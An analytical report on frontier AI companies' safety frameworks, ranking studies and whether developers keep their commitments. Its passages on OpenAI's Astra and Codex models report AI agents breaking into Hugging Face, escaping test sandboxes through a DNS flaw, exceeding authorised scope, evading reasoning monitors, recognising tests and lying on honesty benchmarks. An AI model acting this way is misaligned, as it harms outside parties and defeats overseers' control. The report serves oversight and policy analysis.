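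The ranking also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic leads because of its governance score. OpenAI would lead on the average of the other three dimensions, with about 33 percent to Anthropic's 29. A customer cannot tell from either ranking whose models are safer.

### Are nuclear power and aviation a fair comparison?

Judging this field against industries with decades of practice may seem harsh, since its first framework was published in 2023. Aviation engineers know how often many parts fail because they have records from many flights and accidents. No one has comparable data on how often an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, so a company that published a precise probability would mostly be guessing. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark "aspirational" and say that low scores may be natural at this stage.

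In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI warns that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

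OpenAI has an interest in a lenient standard, but its point is sound for risk analysis. Even the hypothetical company that combined every peer's best provisions scored only 39 percent in that category, which suggests that some of the methods do not exist yet. The comparison is much fairer for governance, because a developer can appoint a risk officer or give internal auditors access to its test records without new science. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

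Safeguards are in between. A developer can already measure how often testers get past its filters, even if it cannot turn that rate into a probability of catastrophe, so it could publish a limit on the rate today.

There is also reason to expect more of AI companies than of early airlines, which improved by learning from crashes that each killed a limited number of people. Developers say that their models might one day contribute to harm on a far larger scale, and society might not get many chances to learn from that. So the comparison with older industries is reasonable as a list of things to aim for, but it is too strict as a pass mark. The 54 percent that peers have already reached between them is a better standard for judging a company today.

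### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at conduct as well as documents. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies from public sources and a company survey, with a cutoff of 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six domains, which together contained 37 indicators. The experts could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

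Safety frameworks are one of the index's six domains. Anthropic received a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers without a published framework, each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index does not cover Microsoft.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. For example, the institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also recommended that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind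 and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

This broadly agrees with the SaferAI study, although the two are not fully independent because the index grades frameworks under the same four headings and would tend to reveal the same gaps. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. A panel with more experts from industry might have given the same documents higher grades, though Mistral would still have had no published framework to grade.

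Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. It told Axios that businesses that use its open-weight models decide how to deploy them and can add the controls their situation requires. It also argued that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

Mistral has a point about some safeguards, because a developer cannot monitor users or block accounts once people run the model on their own computers. An index that rewards such measures will therefore favour closed models. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so the graders had less evidence about them. Mistral signed the EU code, so it may have given the Commission a framework that the public cannot see.

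The objection is weaker as a defence of having no public framework. A developer of open models can still say which dangerous abilities it tests for and what result would stop a release. Under OpenAI's framework, if the company plans to release a model's weights, its testers should also fine-tune the model, as an attacker could. A business that adds its own controls to a Mistral model protects only its own copy, and someone who wants to misuse the model can download a copy without those controls.

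## Whether developers keep their published commitments

A developer adheres to its framework when it keeps the commitments in it. Adherence does not guarantee safety, because a developer can keep a weak commitment and still release a dangerous model.

Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for biological risk before release. It can fail in three ways:

- It releases a new model without running the test, and so breaks a clear rule.
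- It skips the test for a much stronger version of an old model and argues that this version is not "new". It has read an unclear rule in its own favour.
- It states that it ran the test but publishes no result, which leaves the public with no evidence either way.

If a company publishes nothing, only its staff would know whether it kept its promise. Most of the evidence on adherence, including the largest study, has this problem.

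### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

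*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the sixteen companies had done by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

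The researchers used only documents the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team then discussed the disagreements. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, or four points out of 30.

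| Commitment | Average of the 16 companies | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 35% | 33% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 75% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% |
| Publishing capabilities, limits and test results | 64% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% |
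| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% |

The paper gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has full marks for weight security in the tables but appears in the text among the companies that scored zero. Either way, the average is the lowest for any commitment.

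Microsoft earned 22 of the 30 points. One of the eight it missed was for testing by outside experts, which it had specifically promised in July 2023. The researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had kept this promise, although it is one of the easier ones to check. They also gave it no points for publishing safety evaluations or for having a programme to detect insider threats.

### What a missing document shows

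Microsoft may have kept its promises despite these zeros, because the companies had not agreed to publish proof of what they did, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company with excellent security might reveal little about it, because the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each indicator on weight security had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more.

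The scores can also be too generous. Many companies earned full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images because they do not make models that produce either. This gave them four points, as many as Apple earned in total. Every company also got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that later became CAISI. Meta got a point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

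Some of the zeros may also concern models that the original commitments did not cover, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4. Taken literally, it committed a company whose models were all weaker than GPT-4 to very little regarding those models. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best.

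For these reasons, the study measures disclosure better than conduct. It also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that never signed. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. Microsoft had also been running a red team since 2018, years before the commitments.

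The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or companies that already did what the commitments asked may have been more likely to join. The first seven signatories also scored higher than the later ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

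The two researchers who did the scoring initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 judgements, about a quarter, and ambiguous wording was a main cause. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to have "empowered" its trust and safety team. If two researchers with the same documents differ this often, a company can easily choose the reading that suits it.

### A clear limit at xAI

Frontier safety frameworks allow a more precise test, because outsiders can compare a specific promise with a specific release. The Midas Project, which does much of this work, is a campaign group that looks for violations, so its findings need checking against the companies' own documents and replies.

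Gallagher describes several of the group's cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. One concerns the framework xAI published in August 2025, which she says set a limit based on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies. Under that limit, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time.

A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time on MASK. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do.

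xAI's argument has some basis, because a general honesty test may be a poor measure of a coding tool. But honesty matters in coding too. An agent could falsely tell a programmer that it had tested a piece of software, and the programmer might then install that software in a hospital. If xAI thought coding models deserved an exemption, it could have written one into the framework a week earlier.

If Gallagher describes the rule correctly, this is the closest of the recent cases to a plain breach. It had no consequences under California's law, which took effect four months later. The case also shows why numerical commitments are useful, since nobody could have caught xAI breaking a clause that said only what it "may" do.

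xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, whose result Gallagher describes as just inside the limit. She calls it an "honesty rate" of 49 percent, but that would mean the model lied 51 percent of the time, so she probably means that it lied 49 percent of the time. A result so close to the limit could reflect a real improvement, or it could mean that xAI trained the model until it passed. The score alone does not tell us which.

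### An unclear rule at OpenAI

The best-documented dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached this threshold but could not rule it out, because the model had passed all three of the company's warning tests.

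The Preparedness Framework has a table of what a High rating in cybersecurity requires. One of the listed safeguards is protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". In practice, this means measures to stop a model from working against the company while staff use it, for example by copying its own weights to an outside server. This entry makes no exception for models of limited autonomy.

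In the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The dispute is whether that phrase also limits the safeguards column.

OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.3-Codex, but it reviewed the model's actions only afterward. OpenAI concedes in the system card that such monitoring does not prevent harm well enough to support a formal report on the risks of internal use. So it needed its narrower reading of the rule, which did not require such a report.

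The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone triggered the requirement and that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had always meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It said its experts and its Safety Advisory Group believed GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It promised to clarify the rule in future versions. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

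OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. A safeguard is supposed to address the risk listed beside it, and the risk from a misaligned model is smaller if the model cannot act for long on its own.

But two other passages in the Preparedness Framework support the critics. In a separate table, OpenAI wrote that a High rating in *any* tracked area calls for a misalignment safeguards report. GPT-5.3-Codex was also rated High in biology, so this clause would have applied even without the cyber rating. OpenAI could answer that the column is headed "Potential response", which sounds less binding.

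The other passage is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. OpenAI could therefore have written the report, argued in it that the model lacked autonomy, and let the Safety Advisory Group judge the evidence, instead of treating the same argument as a reason that no report was necessary.

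The difference matters because the evidence about autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, the model completed 80 percent of the scenarios, up from 53 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by Irregular, a security company.

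Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert deceptive behaviour but also found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when instructed to. Apollo warned that this may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI made this kind of argument about autonomy.

OpenAI also had time to fix the rule's wording. In November 2025, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, predicted that the company's models would cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already interpreted the rule as the critics do, though with the qualifier "probably". SB 53 would have let OpenAI publish a clearer rule, with a justification, before releasing the model that the rule affected. Instead, OpenAI used that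 model's system card to explain what it had meant by the rule.

The critics' reading is better, but the text is not clear enough to make this a plain breach like the one alleged against xAI. The company interpreted its own rule in its favour, which a court might excuse more readily than a customer would.

The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment. The attack shows that the danger behind the rule was real, but it involved later, experimental models, so it can't settle what the rule required in February.

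### Evaluations that the public has not seen

Google's case began a week after OpenAI's, on 12 February 2026, when the company released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had done further safety evaluations, which in its view showed the launch was safe.

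A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card (a document similar to a system card) for it. Gallagher infers, plausibly but without proof, that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, the public had used a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to evaluations of the old one.

The jump in the score may also be smaller than it looks. Deep Think gives a model more time to reason, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison than Gemini 3 Pro. But users get the whole product, and someone planning a cyberattack benefits from better reasoning whether it comes from a new model or from extra thinking time. Google's first answer was therefore irrelevant, since the rule, as quoted, depends on how much performance improved, even if the underlying model stays the same.

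Google's second answer is a better defence. If the company did evaluate the update before release, it may have done everything the rule required. But the only public evidence of that evaluation is a spokesperson's statement. Publishing even a short table of results would have answered most of the criticism.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed in its Frontier Governance Framework to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

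The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for three later releases: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, so it had not ignored their dangers. For cyberattacks, a reader can learn much the same thing from either document, since OpenAI rated Astra Critical. But the framework has no category for loss of control. Two months after OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, customers therefore could not find out how OpenAI rated Astra on that danger.

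Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately. If it did, it kept its promise to assess the models, and the dispute is about SB 53's separate duty to publish a summary of the assessments carried out under the framework. If it never assigned them, it broke a fairly clear rule.

### Where companies have kept their word

The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex offers some support to both OpenAI's critics and its defenders. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards against *misuse* before it releases a model rated High, and there is good evidence that the company met this requirement.

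OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and built a monitor that checks conversations in two stages. It could also warn, restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Users who often needed the riskier capabilities for legitimate work had to verify their identity. OpenAI also sends high-risk requests to a less capable model, GPT-5.2, according to *Cyber Safety*, its page for software developers. Outsiders can partly check this rerouting, because a security researcher might notice weaker answers to some of her requests.

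OpenAI also published unfavorable results. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (prompts that reliably get past the monitor) and found six that worked completely. Britain's AISI developed one in about ten hours. With repeated attempts, that jailbreak succeeded on about 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests.

OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that such jailbreaks are hard to find and that a user who found one would still face monitoring and a possible ban. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently" minimise the risk, and one can doubt whether these did. But OpenAI had built and tested them, let a government body attack them and published a summary, so it clearly followed its own procedure.

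OpenAI made a simpler promise in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which said the company would keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. It published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex in the week of the release. Anyone can check online whether a company has kept such promises, which is probably one reason companies keep them.

In the White House study, Wang and colleagues also credited Anthropic and OpenAI for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. No other signatory had such an agreement at the time. The researchers also praised a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken on each. The page is Anthropic's own account and may be too favorable, but it gives critics specific claims to check.

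### Why breaches are easier to find

A critic can show that a company broke its framework by finding one missing test or one score above a limit, but showing that a company kept its framework requires records of every test, safeguard and decision that the framework called for. Many of those records are secret, some for good reasons. OpenAI's system card, for instance, contains only a summary of an internal report on cyber safeguards because the full version could help attackers.

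Outsiders also may not see when a safety framework works. If a safety team finds a problem and its company delays a model by a month to fix it, the public may never learn of the delay. But newspapers will report the failure if the company skips the fix and the model then breaks into someone's computers.

The people who collect the evidence have their own interests too. The Midas Project looks for violations, while companies publicise their good behaviour. Gallagher writes that companies seem to set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model. Her examples are consistent with that, but she chose them because they looked like failures. Nobody has taken a random sample of promises from these frameworks and checked how many the companies kept, so there is no reliable estimate of the adherence rate.

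Still, in each disputed case there was real doubt about what the framework required or whether the company had done it, and the company settled that doubt itself and released the model.

Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But a company that gave in to such pressure might treat an uncertain test result as a pass. Its published documents would then show that the model was below the danger threshold and that the company had fully followed its framework.

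An outsider could detect this only by seeing the test results and the discussions about them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make some of that material public. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI used a "flawed and exploitable" environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. To prove what OpenAI knew, the state will need the company's internal records. A court can order OpenAI to produce them, while the Midas Project can only request them.

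## Whether frameworks change development decisions

A framework constrains a developer only when the developer would have decided differently without it. A developer can therefore keep every promise in its framework without being constrained by it. For example, a company might promise to publish a system card with each new model when it would have published the card anyway to attract customers.

A delay that a framework requires may not show that the framework constrained the developer. Suppose Fir, another hypothetical developer, delays a model by a month. Testers have just got past the model's filters, and Fir's framework bars release until they no longer can. If a flood had also closed Fir's data centre for that month, the model would have been late even without the framework.

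Nobody can rerun the month without the framework, so outsiders have to look for signs of constraint:

- The company published the rule before it made the decision. A rule that it writes afterwards may only describe what it had already chosen to do.
- The decision cost the company something, such as sales, computing power or time.
- No other cause is enough to explain the decision. The usual candidates are an incident, a law, the company's reputation and its commercial interests.
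- The company kept the rule once it became expensive to follow.

A framework can constrain a company without producing these signs. A company that expects a model to reach a threshold may spend months building safeguards and then release the model on time. The framework has changed what the company's engineers worked on, but outsiders see no delay.

The table applies the signs to nine decisions. The framework is the most likely explanation for most of the decisions to add safeguards, but incidents explain OpenAI's pauses better than the framework does.

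| Decision | Did a published rule come first? | Cost | Main rival explanation | Did the company keep the rule? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Yes | Moderate | Reputation | Yes, after narrowing it | Framework |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology (July 2025) | Yes | Moderate | Reputation | Yes | Framework |
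| OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity (February 2026) | Yes | Moderate | Law | In part | Framework, backed by law |
| OpenAI restricts internal work on Astra (August 2026) | Yes | High | Incident | Yes | Framework and incident |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (summer 2026) | No | High | Incident | No rule applied | Incident |
| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber features (September 2026) | Yes | Moderate | Reputation and commerce | Yes | Framework |
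| OpenAI pauses training for eleven days (September 2026) | In part | High | Incident | Yes | Incident |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | In part | Moderate | Incidents and investigations | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November 2026) | No | High | Reputation and fear of theft | No rule applied | The company's own judgement |

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

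Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level had one standard for protecting a model's weights and another for preventing misuse. Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company tightened access to the weights and added classifiers, programs that check conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

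Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for such weapons. It said it applied the safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under its policy, that doubt was enough to trigger them.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day as Opus 4 but with the older ASL-2 safeguards. This difference is the best evidence that the policy mattered. The policy's threshold explains why only Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards. Anthropic's reputation and customers do not, because it had the same reputation and much the same customers for both models. SB 53 is not a good explanation either, because California had not yet passed it.

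A sensible company might protect its strongest model more carefully even without a policy, but it might do so months later or with weaker classifiers, because classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate biologists. Anthropic has said that its policy pushed it to develop these safeguards, though it has an obvious interest in claiming that the policy worked.

The timing of one amendment counts against Anthropic. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release for which Anthropic had to meet it. Anthropic's security no longer had to stop insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Such insiders are very hard to stop, so the narrower standard may have been more realistic.

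### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a tool that carries out tasks on the web for its user. OpenAI had no firm evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but as a precaution it treated the agent as High and added the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required.

OpenAI had started to prepare before the release, setting out plans in June for stronger safeguards, more testing, outside experts and extra security. A year later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it recalled this episode and wrote that the framework had "already guided us through other capability transitions". Any company would fear the damage to its reputation from helping a terrorist, which could explain some of this work. Reputation explains less well why OpenAI began as its models neared a threshold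 it had published in April.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI again prepared before any model had reached the threshold. In its December 2025 post *Strengthening cyber resilience*, it wrote that it was planning "as though each new model could reach" the High level. Two months later it released GPT-5.3-Codex with a monitor and identity checks for some users. The checks had a downside for OpenAI because they made the product less convenient for legitimate security researchers.

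SB 53 was in force by then, and OpenAI risked a penalty if it ignored its framework. The law's effect is hard to separate from the framework's here, because the state can enforce only what the company wrote.

In one respect, the same release is also weak evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI. When the High rating seemed to call for safeguards against misalignment during internal use, OpenAI read the requirement narrowly, as described earlier. The framework probably changed how OpenAI protected the public from misuse of the model, but it seems to have had less effect on how OpenAI supervised the model when its own staff used it.

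### The first Critical model

Astra is a harder test because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. The case is also difficult to interpret because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from new tests and expert opinion that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. It announced this the next day and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Continuing work had to take place in isolated environments, with less access to tools and networks. Monitors would read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky actions.

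OpenAI gave the framework as its reason, but the attack is an obvious alternative explanation. Although Astra was not involved in the attack, a company whose agents have just broken into another business would want better security for all its models.

OpenAI's treatment of different models helps to separate these causes. After the attack, OpenAI introduced new monitoring for training and evaluations in which a model can use tools. This applied to every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High. From 7 August, OpenAI required the monitoring for *all* use of Astra with tools, including everyday use by staff. The attack can explain the general rule, but not why Astra got a stricter one as soon as OpenAI concluded that the model might be Critical. OpenAI might have been more careful with its strongest model anyway, but the framework explains the timing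 better than the attack does.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these measures. Many Astra projects were still on hold in mid-August. Constantin reported that Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said then that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

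OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra exploited far more of them than Sol did, and it also found and used two undisclosed flaws. In another test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

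OpenAI still concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release the model. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests when it had no production safeguards, while Astra never did. These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

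OpenAI first offered Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. It said the model's "significant increase in cybersecurity capabilities" called for special care. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Commercial interests alone would not easily explain why OpenAI accepted that risk. Fear of another scandal might, but OpenAI had listed limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard in its framework more than a year earlier.

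Later models rated Critical reached customers more easily. On 27 October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released Terra, a cheap model for office work, to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. OpenAI rated Terra Critical and used the protections it had built for Astra. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity. This was also its first public release rated High in AI self-improvement.

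The change has a reasonable explanation. The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model once its safeguards are good enough, and engineers can reuse safeguards they have already developed. But each new model can also make those safeguards less effective. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights OpenAI's finding that the new Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests. Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

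OpenAI wrote that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz thought the extra monitoring and alignment checks were "not nothing" but doubted they would be enough when they mattered most. The framework sets no numerical limit on how often a model may evade its monitors before OpenAI must hold it back, so the release does not show whether the Critical rule still constrains the company.

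### Two pauses and a shelved model

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks.

OpenAI named both the attack and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. In its September account, however, it said the two-week pause after the attack was "in order to harden our training infrastructure". The Preparedness Framework did not require a general pause after a security failure. The attack is therefore enough to explain the pause, and the framework adds little to that explanation.

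The framework also failed to prevent an earlier and more important decision. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any framework that ties safeguards to capability has this weakness, because if the company's estimate is too low, the framework requires too little of the company, which learns this only when something goes wrong.

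The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training got limited access to the internet by exploiting a badly configured DNS resolver, part of the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI's monitoring detected it, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, until 1 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), a Chinese news report. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, noted that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient.

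This time OpenAI did have a relevant rule. In August it had written that if monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff would have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, or else they were "expected to pause the activity". That rule covered the run in which the model escaped, but OpenAI stopped other work too. It had introduced the rule in response to the first attack, in a blog post rather than in its framework. The incident is still the better explanation for the full pause.

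The pause was more than a gesture. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post from 30 November, OpenAI wrote that it had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in presenting itself as a company that makes sacrifices, but eleven days without training its best models would set back any developer in this industry.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's stated reason was that it needed "more time to meet our safety standards".

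If that account is complete, a safety standard stopped a finished or nearly finished product, which would be the clearest known case of such a standard constraining OpenAI. But the standard was probably not the published framework, in which misalignment is not a tracked category. The reported problem better fits a newer requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, which OpenAI announced in August.

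Other factors could also explain why OpenAI held back the model. The eleven-day pause was still under way and could have disrupted the release schedule by itself. California was about to serve its subpoena, and a third escape by an OpenAI model would have badly damaged the company's reputation. OpenAI also had other products to sell while it waited, including Terra, released in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, so holding back one model probably cost it less than the headlines suggested.

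### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The strongest evidence against constraint comes from Anthropic, the company that published the first frontier safety framework.

Anthropic's original policy had if-then rules like OpenAI's, and the company promised not to go ahead with a model if the required safeguards were not ready. According to the 2023 text, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. But Anthropic could avoid a pause by amending the policy, and version 2.2 let it lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was ahead.

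In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fall behind. It might still delay a dangerous model if it has a significant lead over its competitors, but it does not promise to stop if it lacks such a lead. It now aims to ensure that the benefits of its models outweigh their harms "from the perspective of the world at large".

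Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports. The public may learn more from the reports than from the old policy, but an unfavorable report does not automatically stop anything.

On the day the change was released, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One of his reasons was the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the same pressure.

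Suppose that, after all the tests, experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model could help a novice make a pathogen. An honest report would give that estimate. Under the old policy, staff also had to decide whether to treat the model as having reached the threshold, and deciding that it had could halt the company's most important project. This can distort the answer even if nobody lies, since a manager can ask for one more test or argue that the novices in the trial were unusually skilled. Without an automatic pause, staff have less reason to push the estimate down.

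Karnofsky is probably right about this pressure, but staff would feel it only if they believed the company would obey the rule. His complaint is therefore also evidence that the pause commitment had some force inside Anthropic. Instead of dropping the commitment, Anthropic could have relieved the pressure by letting people with no stake in the release decide whether the model had reached the threshold.

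Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competition as a reason for the change. PC Gamer's headline summarized his argument as being that a pause is "basically pointless when everybody else is blazing ahead". Williams and Freund treat this as a collective action problem, in which each developer might prefer that everyone slow down but loses by slowing down alone. If only Anthropic stopped, its competitors would still build dangerous models and might be less careful.

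This argument is serious, but every developer can use it, including the least careful. Anthropic also already had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the developer back. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, outsiders should not have relied on it.

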